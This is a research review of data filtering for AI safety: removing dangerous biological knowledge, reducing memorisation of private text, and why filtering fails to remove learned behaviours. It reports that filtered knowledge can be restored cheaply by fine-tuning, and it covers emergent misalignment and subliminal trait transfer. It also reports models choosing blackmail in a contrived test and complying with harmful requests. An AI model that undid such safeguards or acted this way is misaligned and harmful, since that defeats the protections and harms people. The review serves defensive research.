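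On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance was 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, or a third. Scores did not drop significantly on tests of general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, prose or code, although the mathematics results were noisy. The effect was much weaker than in Rathi and Radford's work, where exam scores fell to near chance, but the unfiltered model scored low to begin with and the filter targeted a narrower subject. Chen and colleagues did not test how much further training would undo the effect.

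Chen and colleagues also found that a labeller's F1 can be a poor guide to how well it filters. They tried several ways of labelling documents and scored most of them on documents written by a language model. A large model with written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned model reached 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using it as a second stage after the small one. Filtering this way slightly increased dangerous knowledge. They suggest that this is because real web documents differ from the invented ones in their test. Rathi and Radford tested their labellers on real web pages and found that those with a higher F1 generally filtered better.

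Another labeller applied excess loss in reverse to whole documents. It flagged a document if a model specialised in dangerous text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. It scored below both leading methods, and Chen and colleagues did not use it to filter training data.

Filtering had a more durable effect in a larger model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The effect withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford describe this filtering as about ten times more robust than the best safeguards added after training.

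The 300 million tokens are far more than the 0.1 to 2 million in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, but the models, subjects and tests all differ, so the gap is weak evidence about which filter was better. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard with 300 million tokens would still cost less than $100 in computing time, for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing information explains the durability at all. They argue that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow recovery.

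Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous knowledge supplied there, for example by a search tool. Token filtering should have the same weakness, because it too affects only what the model learns in training. This weakness matters more as models search for information themselves, and a larger model may also be better at using what it finds.

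Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help in that case, because a model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject from search results must reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring system more text in which to spot the problem. They also point out that safeguards added after training did hold up in O'Brien and colleagues' tests when the information was in the prompt, so the two approaches cover different weaknesses. This reasoning applies mainly to models that a developer runs on its own servers. Once the parameters are public, the developer can't monitor how the model is used, and users can remove safeguards added after training.

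### Protein models

Durable filtering is especially important for specialised biological models because developers usually publish these models' parameters. Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and elsewhere, studied models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids and learn by filling in hidden ones. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left various sets of viral proteins out of the training data. The labels came from a public database that records each protein's organism, so the experiment shows what document-style filtering can do when labels are much more accurate than those for web text.

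Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had a negligible effect on their loss on other proteins. As in the experiments on medicine, it had more effect on larger models. One test measured how well a model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it. On other proteins, they rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

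The effect of filtering varied considerably between virus families. One family accounted for over three-quarters of the largest model's loss of accuracy in predicting viral sequences, mainly because unfiltered models predicted that family best. They were not very good at predicting most other viruses, so filtering had less knowledge to remove.

A narrow filter had much of the effect of a broad one. In models with 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, raised it by 0.161. The broad filter had a greater advantage in larger models.

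Maiwald and colleagues could restore the lost performance almost completely for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, from well under a dollar for the smallest models, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. These figures exclude the work of finding and preparing the data, which is mostly public for proteins but may not be for other subjects.

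The amount of data needed also rose as a share of the original training data, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the equivalent share fell. Differences in the amount of training data may explain some of this. The protein models all trained on the same amount, so the share rose with the amount needed. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so the share could fall if the training text grew faster than the amount needed.

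Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data that would restore the missing abilities. They see some promise in controlling data, because their models became good at predicting a virus family only after training on it and generalised little from other families.

### Filtering by developers today

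Filtering the training data is already common. In GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, Duan, Kara and colleagues list it as one of five current practices against misuse, along with further training after the main run, monitoring, limits on who can use a model, and evaluations before release. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use some basic form of filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Those filters serve several purposes, including removing toxic or explicit pages, so a model trained with them may still know about weapons.

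Developers of biological models rely on filtering more heavily, and Maiwald and colleagues call it the safeguard of choice in that field. Evo 2's developers trained their genome model without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei. ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of their protein model's training data.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that some developers have cited filtering as a reason it is safe to publish a model's parameters. That argument is weak for models of the sizes tested so far, because restoring the filtered knowledge took little effort. Filtering is more useful when the parameters stay private, because users can't retrain the model freely and the developer can also use monitoring and refusals.

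## How well it reduces word-for-word reproduction of training text

A model can recite training text on any subject, so a labeller has to find the tokens the model has memorised, not tokens about a particular topic. Comparing the model with another that has seen less of the text identifies these tokens well. But the main study of this comparison uses it to correct a model after training, and the best-tested way to prevent recitation during training uses no internal signal.

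### Measuring reproduction

Zhang and colleagues test memorisation by giving a model the opening of a training text and checking whether it continues the text exactly. Researchers commonly use a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

Exact matching is strict and slightly unstable. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had recorded as memorised by the same models. They suspect that small numerical differences between computers were the cause. Exact matching also misses a continuation with one changed word, so many researchers add ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of tokens that two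 texts share in the same order, even with gaps.

Many experiments insert known text into the training data and check whether the model reproduces it. The results depend on what else the researchers insert. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on emails containing secret four-digit codes. Codes that appeared twice left a clear trace when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared twice. Such tests are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how much real text a model would reproduce.

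### A signal for memorised tokens

The signal that Zhang and colleagues study is

$$\omega_t = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})},$$

where $\theta$ is the model under test and "ref" is a reference model with less exposure to the text. This is excess loss with the sign reversed, but here a high value marks a token that the model may have learned too well. The table uses their example sentence, "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", with invented probabilities.

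| Token | Probability, model under test | Probability, reference | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "555" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| "-" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| "0142" | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 9.10 |

The model under test is equally confident about "is" and "0142", so only the comparison with the reference can tell them apart.

In real text, a tenth of the positions can account for much of the total positive signal, but small positive values are common. Across 1.72 million positions, between 47% and 94% had a positive signal, depending on the model and dataset.

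Zhang and colleagues tested whether the signal reflects exposure by using pairs of models that differed in whether their training data included a given sequence. They measured how much including the sequence raised the probability of each token, then tested how well the signal identified the 10% of positions with the largest gains. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random position from this group scores higher than a random position outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Signals from 2.8-billion-parameter models reached 0.95 at predicting the gains in separate 6.9-billion-parameter models, while the model's confidence alone reached 0.48.

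The signal was less accurate, at 0.81, at finding the positions where training on the sequence had changed the model's top choice. This task is harder and more relevant, because a model recites a text only if the correct token is its top choice at every position.

On ordinary training text, positions with a positive signal were 7.7 times as likely as other positions to lie in a stretch of 20 tokens that the model copied exactly. But a positive signal would be a poor label for filtering because about half of all positions or more have one. A developer would need a higher threshold, but Zhang and colleagues don't report precision for any.

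The signal also depends on the reference model. As the reference was trained more on the same sequences, the 20-token ratio fell from about 37 to 1.4. When the reference was a copy of the tested model with added noise, the AUROC for telling memorised sequences from others was only 0.58, compared with 1.00 for reference models that had not seen the sequences. Famous passages appear all over the web, so a developer may struggle to find a competent model that hasn't seen them.

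### Replacing the reference with a probe

To avoid running a second model whenever the first one writes, Zhang and colleagues use the signal once, to calibrate a probe. They run both models over training sequences and separate the positions with a positive signal from the rest. From the activations and gradients in the two groups they calculate two directions: $u$, which recognises activations typical of high-signal positions, and $v$, along which a change makes the memorised token less likely. In the basic version, the probe then computes $s = u^\top h$ from the activations $h$ at one layer for each new token, and if $|s|$ exceeds a threshold, a program changes the activations to

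$$h' = h - \beta s v,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. They usually set the threshold so that the probe responds at about 10% of positions in the calibration text.

In Pythia-6.9B, an open model, this reduced exact reproduction on a set of test sequences from 89% to 7%. The model also became worse at predicting other text, with its perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) rising from 19.5 to 29.2.

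In small test models, the method eliminated exact reproduction when calibrated on high-signal positions, but left it at 18% to 31% when calibrated on random positions and at 35% to 50% on low-signal ones. Using earlier or later checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B as the reference made almost no difference. Correcting every position instead of only those above the threshold raised perplexity by a further 2.4 to 4.1 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried correcting only positions they already knew to be copied. This suppressed reproduction about as well as the normal probe, with a perplexity of 22.4 instead of 24.7, so much of the harm to other text seems to come from the probe flagging positions that weren't copied.

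The downside can be severe when the text is private and the correction is strong. In one test, a seven-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on mathematics problems mixed with 100 fictional customer records.

| Copies of each record | Full records reproduced, before and after | Mathematics accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 0% | 60% → 34% |
| 3 | 77% → 1% | 61% → 22% |
| 8 | 100% → 84% | 60% → 47% |

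A model that produces far fewer exact copies of its training text can still produce many close copies. In Pythia-2.8B, exact copies fell from 46% to 9% of test sequences, while close copies fell only from 42% to 34%.

All of this happens while the model generates text and leaves its parameters unchanged, so the memorised text is still in the model and anyone who controls the model can switch the correction off. Zhang and colleagues did not use their signal or their probe to filter training data, so it is only an inference that either would label such data well. In two small models, the probe distinguished memorised sequences from others with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.93, which is some of the information a labeller would need. But the signal exists only once a model has trained on the text, so a developer who wanted labels before training would have to train one model to find out what it memorises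 and then another on the filtered data.

### Using the signal during fine-tuning

A developer can avoid the extra round by computing the signal as training proceeds. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, do this for fine-tuning on sensitive records. They split the records at random into two halves, train a reference model on one half, and then train the model they want to keep on the other. Its loss for each token is

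$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + w \max(0,\ \omega_t - \epsilon).$$

Both models can learn what the records have in common, such as how an address looks, so the signal stays near zero for those tokens. Only the model being trained can learn a particular patient's details. Once its advantage on a token exceeds $\epsilon$, the penalty multiplies the token's usual gradient by $1-w$. With $w=1$ the gradient disappears, which amounts to loss masking applied to a token only once the model begins to memorise it. With $w>1$ the gradient reverses, which pushes the model to forget the token.

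If the penalty keeps every token in a passage of $L$ tokens below the threshold $\epsilon$, the trained model assigns the whole passage at most $e^{L\epsilon}$ times the probability that the reference model does. For a four-token phone number and $\epsilon = 0.5$, that limit is about seven times. If the reference model assigns the number a probability of one in ten million, the trained model assigns it less than one in a million.

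Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested models of up to eight billion parameters on student essays containing personal information and on clinical cases with patient identifiers. They measured how well several scores could separate private details in the training data from details the model had never seen, which can reveal memorisation before a model reproduces any training text. They report that memorisation fell close to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of performance. These results are the most direct evidence that the signal works as a training label, though only for fine-tuning.

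The method requires the developer to train the reference model, and running it alongside the final model increases computation by up to a third. In the main version, the final model learns directly from only half of the records. The method also assumes that each private detail appears in only one half. If a phone number is in both, both models learn it and the signal cancels out.

Stopping training earlier also reduces memorisation. Memorisation kept rising until training had run roughly ten times as long as the model took to reach its best performance on unseen text. Stopping when that performance peaked removed much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare details in otherwise predictable text, which describes most private information. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, found that models often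 start to reproduce runs of four to six tokens before they reproduce a longer passage. They used this as a signal to stop fine-tuning. Separately, they tested a penalty on such runs, which reduced memorisation by up to 40%.

### The goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, use loss masking to prevent word-for-word reproduction of training text. Their goldfish loss ignores one token in every $k$, usually one in three or four, and the model trains normally on the rest. The ignored tokens are chosen almost at random, without finding out which ones the model has memorised.

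Filtering tokens reduces word-for-word reproduction because a long recitation fails at the first wrong token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.999, and samples each token from its probabilities, will reproduce 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If it has to guess every third token, and gives the correct one a probability of 0.95, it will succeed about 1% of the time.

The ignored tokens have to be the same in every copy of a passage. If they changed at random, the model would eventually train on every token in it. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function, which turns the preceding 13 tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same 13 tokens. If the number is below $1/k$, the next token is ignored in training. A much shorter context would keep the model from learning some common phrases. With seven tokens, for example, it might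 never learn that "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" is followed by "Power".

In an extreme test, a seven-billion-parameter model went through 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times during training. It memorised 84 of them with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss. In a more realistic test, the training data of a 1.1-billion-parameter model included 2,000 articles, each repeated 50 times. With the goldfish loss and $k$ set to 3 or 4, the model's ROUGE-L scores on these articles were mostly in the same range as those of a model that had never seen them. For $k=4$, the model first departed from the original text at an ignored token in 81% of cases, which supports the explanation that ignoring tokens during training disrupts word-for-word reproduction.

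Later tests found similar effects in larger models:

- *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models with up to eight billion parameters after 128 exposures to passages from books. The largest scored above 0.95 on ROUGE-L for most passages with ordinary training, and consistently below 0.4 with the goldfish loss.
- *Democratizing AI* (2025) continued training models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters while ignoring half of the tokens. Exact reproduction stayed near the level for text left out of this training. It rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorised some of the ignored tokens during its original training.
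- *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models whose developers used the goldfish loss throughout the main training run. They choose the ignored tokens while loading the data, which saves time.

The main drawback is that the model learns from only part of the text it reads. With $k=4$, it has to read 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Hans and colleagues found no consistent loss on benchmarks, and when they matched the number of tokens learned from, the model predicted new text about as well as one trained normally. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) confirms in their published models that ignoring more tokens reduces memorisation further but makes the model worse at predicting text. In fine-tuning, *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found the goldfish loss less effective alone than combined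 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The difference was largest when the data contained duplicates.

The goldfish loss works better for long passages than for short secrets. If a phone number takes up three tokens and training skips one token in four, there is a 42% chance that it skips none of the three and the model trains on the whole number. A label based on the likelihood signal would, in principle, mark the digits themselves.

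Goldfish training also doesn't hide that a text was in the training data. Hans and colleagues tried to identify training articles while wrongly flagging only one unseen article in a thousand. A test based on loss identified over 95% of the training articles after ordinary training and under 10% after goldfish training with $k$ at 3 or 4, but a better test that also measured how far a file-compression program can shrink the text still identified more than 60%. Searching through many possible continuations could also recover more text from models trained with a larger $k$, although the model trained with $k=3$ resisted this attack.

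### Weighting tokens by word counts

Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, keep every token in the loss but change its weight. TF-IDF is an old measure from search engines that favours words which are frequent in one document and rare in others. The unscaled weight of a token is

$$w_i' = \text{tf}_i \left(\log\frac{1+N}{1+\text{df}_i} + 1\right),$$

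where $\text{tf}_i$ is the number of times the token appears in its passage and $\text{df}_i$ is the number of passages, out of the $N$ most recent, that contain it. A program then rescales the weights to average 1. This needs no second model and adds less than 3% to the training time.

Tests with 100 inserted passages, each repeated ten times, measured the longest run of tokens that a model's continuation shared with the original. In a 1.1-billion-parameter model with all its parameters fine-tuned, the method cut the average by 58%, from 8.3 tokens to 3.5, and the longest run for any passage from 128 tokens to 18. For five models fine-tuned with LoRA, the average reduction was 14%, which is only about half a token because those models had memorised very little to begin with. Scores on summarising and question answering hardly changed.

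The formula doesn't reliably shift training from common words such as "the" to informative ones such as "gravity", which is how Li and colleagues explain the method's effect. With 128 recent passages, a word found in all of them gets a factor of 1, and a word found in only one gets about 5.2. But "the" might appear 12 times in a passage of 256 tokens, which gives it a weight of 12, while a name that appears once gets 5.2. The method may therefore work partly by giving less weight to distinctive words that appear once, the opposite of what they intended. They compared it only with ordinary training, so the results don't show whether other uneven weights would work as well. They also tested it only in fine-tuning.

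### Predicting memorisation early in training

If developers could tell early in training which passages a model would memorise, they could filter those passages out of the remaining training data. Eichin and colleagues studied this in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. They distinguish recitation, which is memorising sequences that appear more than five times in the training data, from recollection, which is memorising rarer sequences.

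They split each change in a sequence's loss into contributions from the sequence itself, from the other training data, and from weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. A contribution is large if it moves the parameters in the direction that the sequence's own gradient favours. Both kinds of memorised sequence made large contributions to the changes in their own loss. For the repeated sequences, however, the other training data kept pushing the parameters the other way, so the model seems to need the repetitions to restore what it keeps forgetting. The other data barely opposed the rare sequences, which may be why a few exposures were enough. Removing duplicates should therefore reduce recitation of repeated text but do little about recollection of rare text, even though private details are most likely to be in the rare text. Some researchers argue that models have to memorise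 rare examples to perform well on them.

In a model with one billion parameters, the loss on memorised sequences had begun to separate from the loss on others within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000 of 143,000, a simple classifier using the loss and several measures from the analysis predicted with 90.6% accuracy which sequences the final model would memorise. With the loss alone, it reached 84.4%. The gap was wider in the largest model, where accuracy was 88.3% with all the measures and 77.3% with the loss alone.

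These figures come from only 128 sequences per model, half of them memorised. In a real corpus the memorised share is far smaller. If it were one in 100, and the classifier were 90% accurate on both memorised and unmemorised sequences, only about one in 12 of the sequences it flagged would be memorised. Eichin and colleagues also say that computing their measures for a whole training set is infeasible. The loss takes much less computation. In the one-billion-parameter model at step 10,000, the loss alone predicted memorisation better than the other measures, which reached only 75.0% without it.

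### Near-copies

Removing every exact copy of a passage from the training data doesn't always stop a model from producing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and found about 152,000 sequences of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

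Each of the surviving sequences examined had near-copies in the training data, such as versions of a quotation with slightly different wording or punctuation, which a search for exact matches misses. Deleting every passage that shared five or more tokens in a row with a target reduced the surviving share to about 1%. Most of what remained was text that a model can work out without having seen it, such as counting in Roman numerals.

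A model can learn to reproduce a text it has never seen whole. In one experiment, researchers made 2,000 versions of a recent text of about 250 tokens, replacing different tokens at random in each, and fine-tuned models on them. Even with half the tokens replaced, a model with only 500 million parameters learned to complete the original exactly. The replacements differ from version to version, but the correct token keeps reappearing, so it becomes the most probable choice at every position.

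Liu and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the goldfish loss, which also leaves gaps in the tokens it trains on. Identical copies of a text have the same gaps, but changing one word changes the hash that determines the gaps for the next 13 tokens. With $k=4$, a token skipped in one version then has a three-in-four chance of being trained on in the other. After a few such edits in different copies, the model may have trained on every token. Hans and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

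A labeller that recognised a phone number in any wording would avoid the problem, provided it caught nearly every copy. If it caught 90% of copies and its errors were independent, it would still miss at least one of ten copies 65% of the time. One missed copy may do little harm, judging by the customer records. The model never reproduced a record in full after training on one copy, but usually did after training on three. But a labeller's errors are unlikely to be independent, because near-copies look alike, so a labeller that misses one may miss them all.

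Repetition within the same document can instead reduce memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models to write a secret code. When the code was also visible in the input, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it later without that text, even after many repetitions. When the code was hidden in the input, the models memorised it. This suggests a disadvantage of token removal. If a labeller removes the first mention of a phone number but misses the second, the model can no longer copy the number and has to memorise it to predict it. Loss masking leaves the first mention readable, so the missed one should cause less memorisation.

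## Behaviours that filtering flagged examples fails to remove

Rathi and Radford found that filtering can remove much of a model's medical knowledge. However, filtering often fails to remove habits, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Most tests of this use the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to act as an assistant by imitating example responses. Developers have good reason to filter at this stage. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) compared finished Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two scored about the same on a range of safety tests, so later training seems to contribute little to safety, at least in Gemini.

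### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Rosser and Lee (2026) tested filtering on the open model OLMo 3 7B. They started from a version that had finished pretraining and "mid-training", a further stage focused on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. To save compute, they fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the published fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the starting one: using bold and structured formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning politically liberal, favouring the Chinese government's views, validating users' feelings, and refusing harmful requests.

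They scored every example for its likely contribution to each behaviour, using four kinds of labeller:

- A probe compared the example's average activations with those of responses that strongly showed the behaviour or its opposite.
- An activation-shift method looked for examples on which fine-tuning had changed the model's activations in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the behaviour.
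- EK-FAC, a form of influence function, estimated how much the example had affected the behaviour.
- A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read the example and rated it from −5 to 5.

For each behaviour and method, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model from the same starting point and compared it with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. Targeted filtering clearly reduced refusals, but for most other behaviours it did no better than random removal. With only 100 test questions per behaviour, the comparison could have missed a small advantage, but it would have shown if a behaviour had disappeared.

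The most surprising result is that models retrained after the 10% filter told users "your feelings are valid" as often as before. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and 1.2% contain "feeling" at all. The filter removes 2,500 examples, several times more than it would need to remove all of these.

The drop in references to ethical frameworks after filtering with the probe is not good evidence that the filter worked, because that training run largely failed to turn the model into an assistant. The model scored like the starting version on every other behaviour too.

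In another experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold formatting and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusals did not increase. Refusals returned when they added the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked in the top 25% for refusal. Refusal therefore depends on examples that a labeller can find, while most of the other behaviours can arise from data with no obvious connection to them.

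### Harmful data from a known source

Filtering might have failed because the labels were inaccurate. To test this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The ordinary conversations alone do not cause it. For each labelling method, they removed the 6,000 examples it selected, retrained the model and asked it eight questions 100 times each.

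| How they chose the examples | Share of the harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Influence estimates (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation shifts | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0% |

The labellers can clearly find harmful examples that come from a distinct source. But this test was easier than filtering OLMo's own data, because half of the examples were harmful and each method could remove half of the total. It doesn't show whether the methods can find subtler causes.

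The share of harmful examples removed also doesn't fully predict how misaligned the trained model will be. Filtering with influence estimates removed more harmful examples than filtering with activation shifts, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. Some of the financial examples may teach misalignment more strongly than others, although chance differences between training runs could also contribute.

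Filtering has also reduced a harmful behaviour that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, which had learned to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It learned this in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses. Removing the 30,000 response pairs, out of 378,000, that a probe ranked highest reduced harmful responses by 63%. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so the behaviour was visible in the training data, as with refusal in OLMo 3.

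*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on only the "safest" 5% of a dataset followed instructions as well as a model trained on all of it, and scored substantially lower for "evil" behaviour. The "evil" score also rose with the amount of training data, so some of the reduction may have come simply from using less data.

### Mild examples that escape labelling

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) gives seven possible explanations for why filtering fails to remove a behaviour. The simplest is that the labeller catches the obvious examples but misses the mild ones, and the model generalises from the mild ones. For example, the labeller might miss a response that is sympathetic but doesn't call anyone's feelings valid.

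The Google DeepMind researchers studied whether Gemini doubts that the year is 2026, chooses blackmail in a contrived test, and expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. They took Gemini 3 Flash before fine-tuning and trained it on responses to 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. The model doubted dates and chose blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but mostly did neither when the responses came from OLMo's data, so it must have learned these two traits from Gemini's responses.

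They then singled out the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date. When they used OLMo's responses for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest, the date confusion disappeared. When they dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses for the rest, the confusion was almost unchanged. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

Replacing a response shows the model another way to behave, whereas deleting the example leaves it to generalise from the remaining data. Consistent with this, Goodfire found that swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the flagged pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, compared with 63% for deleting the pairs. Rewriting flagged text may therefore change a behaviour more effectively than masking or removing it.

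Google DeepMind could not tell whether the behaviour persisted after filtering because of mild examples or something broader. The date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses in a random mixture, so its cause seems to be spread over many examples, which is consistent with both explanations.

Rosser and Lee's results are harder to explain by mild examples that the judge missed. They told their judge to look for indirect signals, such as deference and excessive hedging, but removing the examples it flagged still worked no better than removing random ones for most behaviours. Coding problems are also unlikely to contain mild political opinions. Rosser and Lee also stripped the markers for bold text from the training data, and the model used bold in as many of its answers as before. A marker is either present or absent, so there is no mild version for a labeller to miss. However,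 this was a quick exploratory project, and the counterintuitive result needs replication.

### Traits passed on through a teacher's text

A model can also pick up a trait from text written by another model with that trait, even when the text contains no trace of it. This is called subliminal learning. In an example from *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model that its favourite colour is emerald and have it write sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers without showing it the instruction, and the student becomes more likely to name emerald as its favourite colour.

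Cloud and other researchers discovered the effect and found that it can transmit misalignment as well as harmless preferences. They also proved a theorem that helps explain it, which *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any text the teacher generates moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. This holds whatever the text is about, so a content filter has nothing to detect. In the number experiments, the trait still passed to the student after a format filter discarded 23% to 38% of the sequences, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

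A token-level filter might still work, because a few tokens may carry most of the signal. Egan and colleagues cite research that traced the effect to sparse "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. That research used loss masking on these tokens as a defence, but a developer has to know which trait to look for to find them. Egan and colleagues avoid this requirement by examining parameters instead of data. They fine-tune a model separately on several datasets from one teacher, look for a change common to all the runs, and remove it from the model. So far they have tested this on preferences for particular animals.

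Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the failures in OLMo and Gemini. The theorem requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The students also didn't simply copy their teachers, since they doubted dates less often and chose blackmail more often. OLMo's fine-tuning responses came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which did not start from OLMo's parameters either. Researchers also disagree about how general subliminal learning is, and some argue that it is an artefact of LoRA.

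Rosser and Lee use "subliminal" more loosely, for a behaviour taught by weak hints spread across all the data. Their results don't rule out such hints, which would explain why coding problems were enough to produce most of the behaviours and why removing any particular tenth of the data made little difference.

### Personas learned before fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee favour another explanation. Before fine-tuning, a model has already learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including AI assistants. Fine-tuning may mainly teach it to play the assistant consistently, and the assistant's habits then appear together. If so, any data that makes the model act as an assistant will bring out the liberal lean or the both-sides framing, even if the data contains no examples of either.

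OLMo had plenty of opportunity to learn such a role during mid-training, because the data already included Tulu 3, a collection its developers later used for much of the fine-tuning data. When Rosser and Lee made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay,", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. A clear difference remained for bold formatting, validation of feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that were weaker after training on code alone.

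They also cut off the fine-tuned model's responses just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. They concluded that most of the behaviours were already present in the mid-trained model, but that fine-tuning had taught it to refuse and to validate feelings.

This explains most of the results well, including why refusal can be filtered out. It does not explain why filtering failed to remove "your feelings are valid", which the model learned in fine-tuning and which only a few dozen examples state openly. Rosser and Lee repeated the experiment for two behaviours with a model that had skipped mid-training and so had seen less assistant-like text. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings, which suggests that earlier exposure is at least part of the reason filtering fails.

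The Gemini results are evidence against a simple version of the idea, in which the model infers that it is Gemini and adopts all of Gemini's traits. Negative emotion, unlike the other two traits, depended on the choice of prompts and hardly at all on which model wrote the responses. A narrower version still looks plausible for blackmail. Google DeepMind's researchers suggest that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, so training on its role-play also increases blackmail. Gemini's responses to 89 prompts, in a mixture of 10,000, were enough to produce an increase.

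### From fine-tuning examples to pretraining tokens

All these tests removed whole examples from a small fine-tuning set, so they provide little direct evidence about filtering tokens in pretraining. Finer labels would probably not have helped, because a token filter removes less of each flagged example, and the spread-out causes that made the document-level methods fail would remain in the rest. Stripping the bold markers, which was close to token filtering, also failed.

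An advantage of filtering in pretraining is that the model has no earlier stage in which it could have learned the behaviour. Token filtering in pretraining should be more reliable for specialised knowledge than for habits and attitudes, because a model can't work out the treatment for a bone cyst from coding problems but can apparently pick up an assistant's manner from them.

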